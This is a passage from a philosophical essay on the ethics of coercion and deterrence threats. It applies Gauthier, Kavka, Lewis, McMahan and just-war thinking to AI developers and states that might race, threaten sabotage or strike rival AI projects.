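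Under this rule, A can't improve its position by threatening to do 40 of harm, because carrying out the threat would not save A from any loss. The parties therefore split the 100 equally. The rule does allow competition. In the earlier example of the two hot-dog vendors, the second vendor harms the first by working on the same beach, cutting the first's earnings from $600 to $300 a day. But if the second stayed away for the first vendor's sake, it would earn $80 at the airport instead of the $200 it could earn alone on the beach. The rule therefore allows it to go to the beach, or to accept $160 a day to stay away.

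A developer that would lose by stopping could defend racing in the same way. It couldn't justify threatening to damage a rival's systems to get a larger share of the profits. But if the rival's project would greatly harm the developer, the exception might allow sabotage to prevent that harm. Under Gauthier's rule, the same act of sabotage can therefore be allowed or forbidden, depending on whether it protects what a party has or gets it something more.

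Lehning's main objection is that Gauthier fixes people's rights before they start to bargain. Each person starts with their own talents and possessions, and much of the result depends on how much they have. Lehning asks why, if morality depends on agreement, people don't have to agree on these rights too. He thinks Gauthier's theory would be stronger if people first agreed on their rights and then on how to divide the gains from cooperation.

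Rawls didn't think it made sense to calculate what each person would have produced outside society. The calculation is easier for two states, since each can develop AI without an agreement with the other. But it still doesn't show that a country deserves better terms because it happens to have more chips.

### Why would a strong party give up its threats?

A party that gains from threats may have no reason to accept Gauthier's starting point. If A gets 65 with a threat and 50 without it, A would be worse off under this fairer starting point unless preparing the threat used up more than 15 of the 65.

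The answer can change when both sides can make threats. In the earlier example, each party had less than 50 left after spending on threats, so both would gain from an enforceable agreement to give them up. Rivals with roughly equal power may therefore accept a fair starting point out of self-interest, if each can check that the other has given up its threats.

Gauthier also thought that gains from force were hard to keep. He imagined slave owners who wanted to save the cost of guards and whips by asking their slaves to keep working voluntarily. Once the owners put away the whips, the slaves would have no reason to keep working. A developer that slows down only because it fears sabotage will likewise want better terms as soon as it can protect its systems. People willing to cooperate may also refuse to deal with anyone who tries to profit from force.

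These answers are somewhat convincing for developers that will need each other for years. They are much less convincing for a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which could easily keep up its threats and might not need anyone's cooperation. If morality is only what benefits everyone who bargains, it is hard to explain why such a state should ignore its power. Rawls's view avoids this problem because it doesn't require justice to benefit the strong, but it gives a purely selfish state no reason to be just.

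Rawls's remark also doesn't show that every gain from bargaining power is unfair. A union that can afford a long strike gets better terms than one that can't, and many countries protect the right to strike while forbidding unions to destroy the factory. This suggests that fairness depends partly on which threats the rules allow, and AI developers have few agreed rules of this kind.

### What is wrong with coercion

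Coercion can seem objectionable even when nobody violates a right. Garnett describes someone who will end a relationship unless their partner, who is deeply in love, leaves a religious community. Nobody has a right to a relationship, so this isn't coercion by Wertheimer's test, but many people would say it is. Garnett thinks they have noticed something real. He distinguishes coercion as a wrong, which usually involves a threat to violate someone's rights, from coercion as something bad for the victim. In the second sense, the victim has to do what another person wants because that person has left them no reasonable alternative.

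Someone can be subject to another's will in this way without losing any options. Garnett imagines a highwayman who would have died of a heart attack if his victim had refused to pay. The highwayman still coerced the victim, who didn't know he could safely keep his money. Likewise, a developer that gives in to a bluff about sabotage submits to its rival as much as if the threat had been real.

This concern applies less directly to companies than to people. Garnett describes something that makes a human life go worse, and companies don't have lives in that sense. If a company slows down because of a competitor's threat, its staff may lose some control over their work. If a government gives in to a threat, its citizens may lose their say over decisions that affect their safety, which is a stronger reason for concern.

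A complaint about unfair taking is different because it concerns what each side ends up with. In Zimmerman's example, the factory owner who had no part in the kidnapping may take unfair advantage of the worker without coercing him. Conversely, if B insisted on keeping 90 of the 100 and A used a threat to make B accept 50, the division could be fair, but its fairness wouldn't justify the threat.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen White objects that a threat makes the victim responsible for whether the other party carries it out. This can be unfair even when the threatener has a right to do what it threatens. A developer that says "slow down or we'll keep racing" may similarly make its rival responsible for stopping a danger that the developer could itself reduce. The objection is weaker if the developer would lose its lead by slowing down alone, because it then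 has a reason to make its restraint conditional. If the developer could easily take precautions but withholds them as a bargaining tool, the objection is stronger.

None of these complaints covers harm to people outside the bargain. Suppose A uses a threat to gain 15 from B, and the threat carries a 5 per cent chance of a war in which other countries would lose 1,000. Their expected loss is 50, more than three times A's gain. A and B could also harm outsiders without threatening anyone, for example by agreeing to share the profits from a reckless project.

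A threat that forces a dangerous project to stop may protect people who have no part in the negotiations. Immanuel Kant argued that coercion can be justified when it prevents someone from violating another's freedom, but he was writing about a state enforcing its laws. No such authority stands above the United States and China, so each would have to judge its rival's project for itself and would have a strong incentive to overstate the danger. Companies are subject to governments, so a law could make every developer slow down without requiring one company to police another.

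Coercion also affects whether the victim should keep its side of the deal. Thomas Hobbes thought agreements made out of fear were binding, but most legal systems refuse to enforce a contract signed at gunpoint. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the principles of the United Nations Charter. A state that won a slowdown by threatening to bomb data centres might therefore have to keep up the threat, because its rival could argue that the treaty had never been valid. If it had bought the slowdown with a share of its profits instead, it would have less need of threats to maintain the deal.

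## Whether one may threaten what it would be wrong to do

Nuclear deterrence seems to depend on threatening something terrible. A state that threatens to destroy its attacker's cities may prevent a war. But if the attack comes anyway, carrying out the threat would kill millions of people who had no part in it. Frederick Kroon recounts in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that strategists of the 1950s thought a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that it could still be rational to threaten one. Philosophers later asked whether it could also be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do. (The figures in this section are illustrative.)

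### Kavka's paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if it correctly and reasonably believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, it probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people if the act happens.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the act.
3. The act and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the act or less.
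4. If the act happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of suffering a nuclear attack that would kill 50 million people. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but retaliation would kill another 50 million. The intention reduces the expected number of deaths from 10 million (20 per cent of 50 million) to 1 million (1 per cent of 100 million). Yet if the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill 50 million people and save nobody.

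Kavka adds the moral assumption that when an enormous amount is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. He applies it only to preventing great harm, and only where people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice. There must also be at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. With these limits, even someone who thinks such killing is always wrong could accept the assumption. It implies that the state should form the intention to retaliate, but the fourth condition implies that acting on that intention would be wrong.

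This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is hard to give up. If a man plans a murder and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, he seems as bad as a murderer. Conditional intentions seem no different. A man who has resolved to kill his neighbour at the next insult isn't innocent just because the neighbour never insults him again.

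Kavka replies that the principle makes the morality of an intention depend only on the act intended, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it works, the defender never has occasion to act on it. The defender may also have no desire to retaliate, unlike the man with the neighbour.

He also concludes that a rational and good leader couldn't form the intention, because she would know that she had conclusive reasons not to act on it, though a vengeful leader could. The good leader might therefore, he argues, have a duty to make herself worse, for example through re-education that taught her to value revenge above innocent lives. A leader who was already vengeful might have a duty not to reform.

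A strict utilitarian can accept all this, and someone who thinks that only a person's character and will matter can reject it. Kavka thought most people's moral beliefs lie between these two views, so the paradox is a problem for them.

### Does a right intention make the act right?

David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing that retaliation itself is rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his 1984 argument. On this argument, it is rational to form the intention to retaliate if doing so best serves one's aims. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliation must be rational too, even though it achieves nothing by the time it happens.

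MacIntosh notes that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. He also reports Mark Vorobej's objection that it is best to be disposed to retaliate before an attack, but not afterwards. Someone who chooses dispositions for their results should therefore drop this one as soon as deterrence fails. A rational person would know this in advance, so she couldn't form the intention to retaliate. MacIntosh answers that it can be rational to change what one wants, so that one would prefer to retaliate. Morally, this looks much like the self-corruption that troubled Kavka.

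In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of his earlier defence. He discusses a puzzle of Kavka's in which a rich man will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she then sincerely intends to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she keeps the money even if she doesn't drink the toxin. Kavka thought she would have no reason to drink it, but Gauthier thinks she should, because forming the intention and acting on it leaves her better off than never forming it.

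A failed threat doesn't pass this test, because carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made it. Gauthier allows an exception for threats that belong to a profitable policy. If a firm has gained 30 from its policy of punishing price cuts, it can rationally spend 10 to punish a rival that cuts prices anyway. But no earlier gains could make up for utter disaster, so he concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat".

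David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on an officer who is ready to retaliate, who may be both a protector of his country and a man prepared to commit a massacre.

But Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a leader wouldn't know how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterattack could save the rest by destroying the enemy's unfired missiles. A counterattack might therefore be the right choice. So a state could intend to launch only whatever counterattack, if any, would be right. Lewis thought this would frighten any enemy enough. Intending anything worse would add danger for no benefit, so it would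 be wrong to form that intention as well as to act on it.

This solution is convincing if the limited threat deters. But if an enemy thought a scrupulous leader would almost never judge a counterattack to be right, it might not fear the threat, and Kavka's problem would return.

### Absolute prohibitions and emergencies

Others kept the principle about intentions and accepted its consequences. In *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961), the theologian Paul Ramsey condemned deterrence that relied on threats to cities. He later defended threats against military targets, arguing that the prospect of unintended civilian deaths from such strikes would be enough to deter. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that Western deterrence did depend on an intention to kill the innocent. They thought no result could justify this intention,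 so the West had to give up its deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

Michael Walzer agreed in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the threat was immoral, but thought that states could be justified in making it. He argued that a community may break the rules of war in a "supreme emergency", when it faces imminent and catastrophic defeat, as Britain did early in the Second World War. He thought that nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent, and that states had a duty to look for a way out. A difficulty with this argument is that it can excuse a state from the rules for as long as the state fails to find a way out.

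In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) opposed nuclear deterrence but thought the argument from intentions was a poor reason to oppose it. If the ban on wrongful intentions isn't absolute, the benefits of peace might outweigh it. If it is absolute, successful deterrence is as wrong as nuclear war, which even critics of deterrence seldom accept. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops condemned any intention to kill the innocent as part of deterrence, but gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance".

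McMahan imagines two countries that face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked, while Incertia's leaders have deliberately not decided. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate. Incertia looks less resolute, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, and its leaders would then have a 50 per cent chance of retaliating. Incertia is more likely to use its weapons (2.5 per cent against 1 per cent), yet under the argument from intentions, only Sinceria does wrong.

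He suggests instead that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy under which others might do it in one's name. Under this principle, both countries can be in the wrong, and the strength of the objection depends on the size of the risk and on what would happen without the policy. Anton Markoc went further in a 2016 thesis, arguing that intentions make no difference to whether an act is permissible. McMahan's principle seems the better guide for policy, since outsiders can estimate risks more easily than they can read a leader's intentions.

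### Bluffing and automatic retaliation

A state could try to avoid the problem by bluffing. Suppose, in the first example, that the risk of spies exposing a bluff makes the chance of an attack 5 per cent instead of 1. The expected number of deaths is then 2.5 million, compared with 1 million for a sincere threat, although the bluffing state would never kill anyone. The bluff would save more lives than the sincere threat only if it kept the chance of an attack below 2 per cent.

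Kavka thought bluffing would generally be promising, and that few real cases would meet his conditions. McMahan was more doubtful about bluffing, because nuclear weapons need a long chain of command. The officers have to be willing to fire if ordered, or the enemy will soon find out that they aren't. So even if the president is bluffing and doesn't intend to fire, other people do intend to fire if ordered. Voters in a democracy can't knowingly choose a bluff either, since a candidate who promised one would give it away.

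McMahan also imagines a leader who alone can release the weapons, keeps her bluff secret and is certain never to fire. The officers below her still intend to obey an order to fire, so the policy is wrong according to the argument from intentions. He thinks she would have a duty to adopt it, because it would protect millions of people with no risk that the weapons would be used.

Alternatively, a state could build a machine that retaliates automatically, so that nobody would have to make a wrongful decision after an attack. But the people who switch on the machine arrange for it to kill innocent people under certain conditions, much like someone who sets a lethal trap. The machine also removes the chance that someone will refuse to fire. If there were a 1 per cent chance that it would start a war by mistake and kill 100 million people, that would add 1 million expected deaths, doubling the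 total to about 2 million. Automatic retaliation makes the threat more credible, but the decision to build the machine needs the same moral defence as the threat.

### Holding innocent people hostage

Deterrence may wrong people even if nobody ever carries out the threat. Ramsey compared it to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front of every car. Drivers might become so careful that no baby was hurt, but this would still be a terrible way to regulate traffic. Walzer replied that the babies would be tied up and in constant danger, whereas people under nuclear threat mostly lead normal lives. This difference makes the wrong less serious, but it doesn't permit a state to use other people's lives to control their government.

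Self-defence doesn't provide that permission either. Daniel Farrell's *Justification of Deterrent Violence* defends some deterrent violence against people whose own wrongful conduct forces others to choose between harming them and being harmed. Most people in an enemy's cities haven't forced that choice on anyone. Lewis stressed this about Soviet citizens, whom he saw as victims of the government that the United States wanted to deter.

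The hostage objection doesn't depend on what the threatener intends. It applies to automatic retaliation, which puts the same people at risk. It also applies to Ramsey's own defence of strikes on military targets, if the threat works because the enemy fears for its civilians. A secret and perfectly safe bluff is the hardest case, because it uses people as hostages without endangering them. If taking hostages is wrong mainly because it puts them at risk, McMahan's secret bluffer does little wrong.

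### Sabotage before any attack

Kavka and his critics wrote about nuclear weapons, so what follows extends their arguments to AI. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in some ways easier to justify than a threat to destroy cities. Corrupting a training run might kill nobody. If the project were dangerous enough, the sabotage might be right in itself, and threatening it would then raise no paradox.

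But under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, and so before any attack. They might do so often, as the players did in the exercises Abecassis described. Kavka's defence of a wrongful threat applies only if the defender will almost certainly never have to carry it out. If an act of sabotage would be wrong, a state that expects to commit it every few years can't use that defence to justify threatening it.

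In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. But a government that adopted the deterrence regime they suggest would still need to know when it would be justified in acting.

The just-war tradition, the body of thought about when and how it is right to fight, usually separates pre-emptive from preventive attacks. A pre-emptive attack forestalls one that is about to happen. In 1841, after British forces had destroyed an American ship that was helping Canadian rebels, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that self-defence required an "instant, overwhelming" necessity. Walzer thought this too strict. He would allow a first strike if a rival clearly intends harm, is actively preparing for it, and would become much more dangerous if one waited. He rejected preventive wars fought only because a rival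 is growing stronger.

An AI project seems to meet Walzer's third condition more easily than the other two, since a rival that gained a decisive strategic advantage might then be impossible to resist. A company that trains a larger model is preparing something powerful, but it may only want to sell it. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce weapons, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack. The purpose of an AI data centre is usually even less clear than that of a reactor.

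Loss of control of AI doesn't fit these conditions well, because a developer can endanger other countries without wanting to harm them. A better comparison may be a neighbour who stores explosives carelessly. Others may have a right to stop him, but they should warn him first and do no more damage than necessary.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, comes closest to setting just-war limits for AI. The notes accept military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Any force should be aimed at preventing superintelligence and should stop once the threat is clearly gone. These limits are partly meant to prevent misuse. A treaty would also make it less likely that one frightened government would decide alone which projects to attack, although a country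 that hadn't signed could question the others' right to decide.

Force must also be proportionate. Suppose a strike on a data centre would kill 200 people but remove a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill a million, preventing 10,000 deaths on average. If the strike also brought a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill a million, the risk of war alone would add 20,000 deaths on average, more than the strike would prevent. The traditional ban on attacking civilians matters too, because a data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI project, and most of its staff are civilians. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes how the war between Iran and the United States and Israel has blurred the distinction between civilian and military targets.

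The ethics of deterrence in AI seems to have attracted little work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, as an open research question, which actions are permissible in response to provocations. Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic come closest in their work on AI-enabled weapons. They argue that a state must consider how other states will see its preparations, and that it should develop these weapons in ways that make others less likely to feel threatened and rush out their own without enough testing. If the same duty applies to frontier AI, a state that hides its projects is partly to blame for a rival's mistaken attack.

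### Threatening to race again

A developer might hold back but threaten to race if its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is often the best reply for a company that cares only about profit, so the company could easily intend to carry out the threat. But if it believes that a race could kill people everywhere, racing in response may be wrong even when it is profitable. The company then faces Kavka's moral paradox, but not the puzzle about rationality that occupied Gauthier.

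Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if only the rival races, 15 per cent if both race, and zero if neither does. Without the threat, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of racing, so the overall risk is 6 per cent. If the threat cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls to 3 per cent. But if the rival races anyway, carrying out the threat raises the risk from 10 per cent to 15. The threat lowers the overall risk only if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 40 per cent.

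Even when the threat makes the world safer, it has a one-in-five chance of failing here, much larger than the small risk Kavka had in mind. Under McMahan's principle, this would count heavily against the threat, though the reduction in overall risk might still outweigh it. If a government makes the threat, its citizens would also be supporting a policy that could endanger the world in their name.

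Some people would deny that racing again is wrong, because they think the world would be much worse off if the rival won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral case for racing depends on a belief like this. They think their arguments that racing is against a country's own interests undermine the moral case too.

The hostage objection depends on what the rival fears. If the rival holds back to protect its lead or its profits, the danger to outsiders is a side effect of the threat, and the question is whether the benefits justify the risk. But if it holds back because two hurried projects might cause a catastrophe, the threat works by endangering everyone, including people in countries with no frontier developers, which makes it closer to Ramsey's example of the babies.

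Lewis's solution may help here. A developer could threaten to resume only as fast as necessary to stop its rival from winning, much as Lifland proposes for the United States. Suppose this slower race would carry a 12 per cent risk instead of 15, and the rival would have a 25 per cent chance of racing under the milder threat instead of 20. The overall risk would again be 3 per cent, but if the threat failed, the developer would add only 2 percentage points of risk instead of 5.
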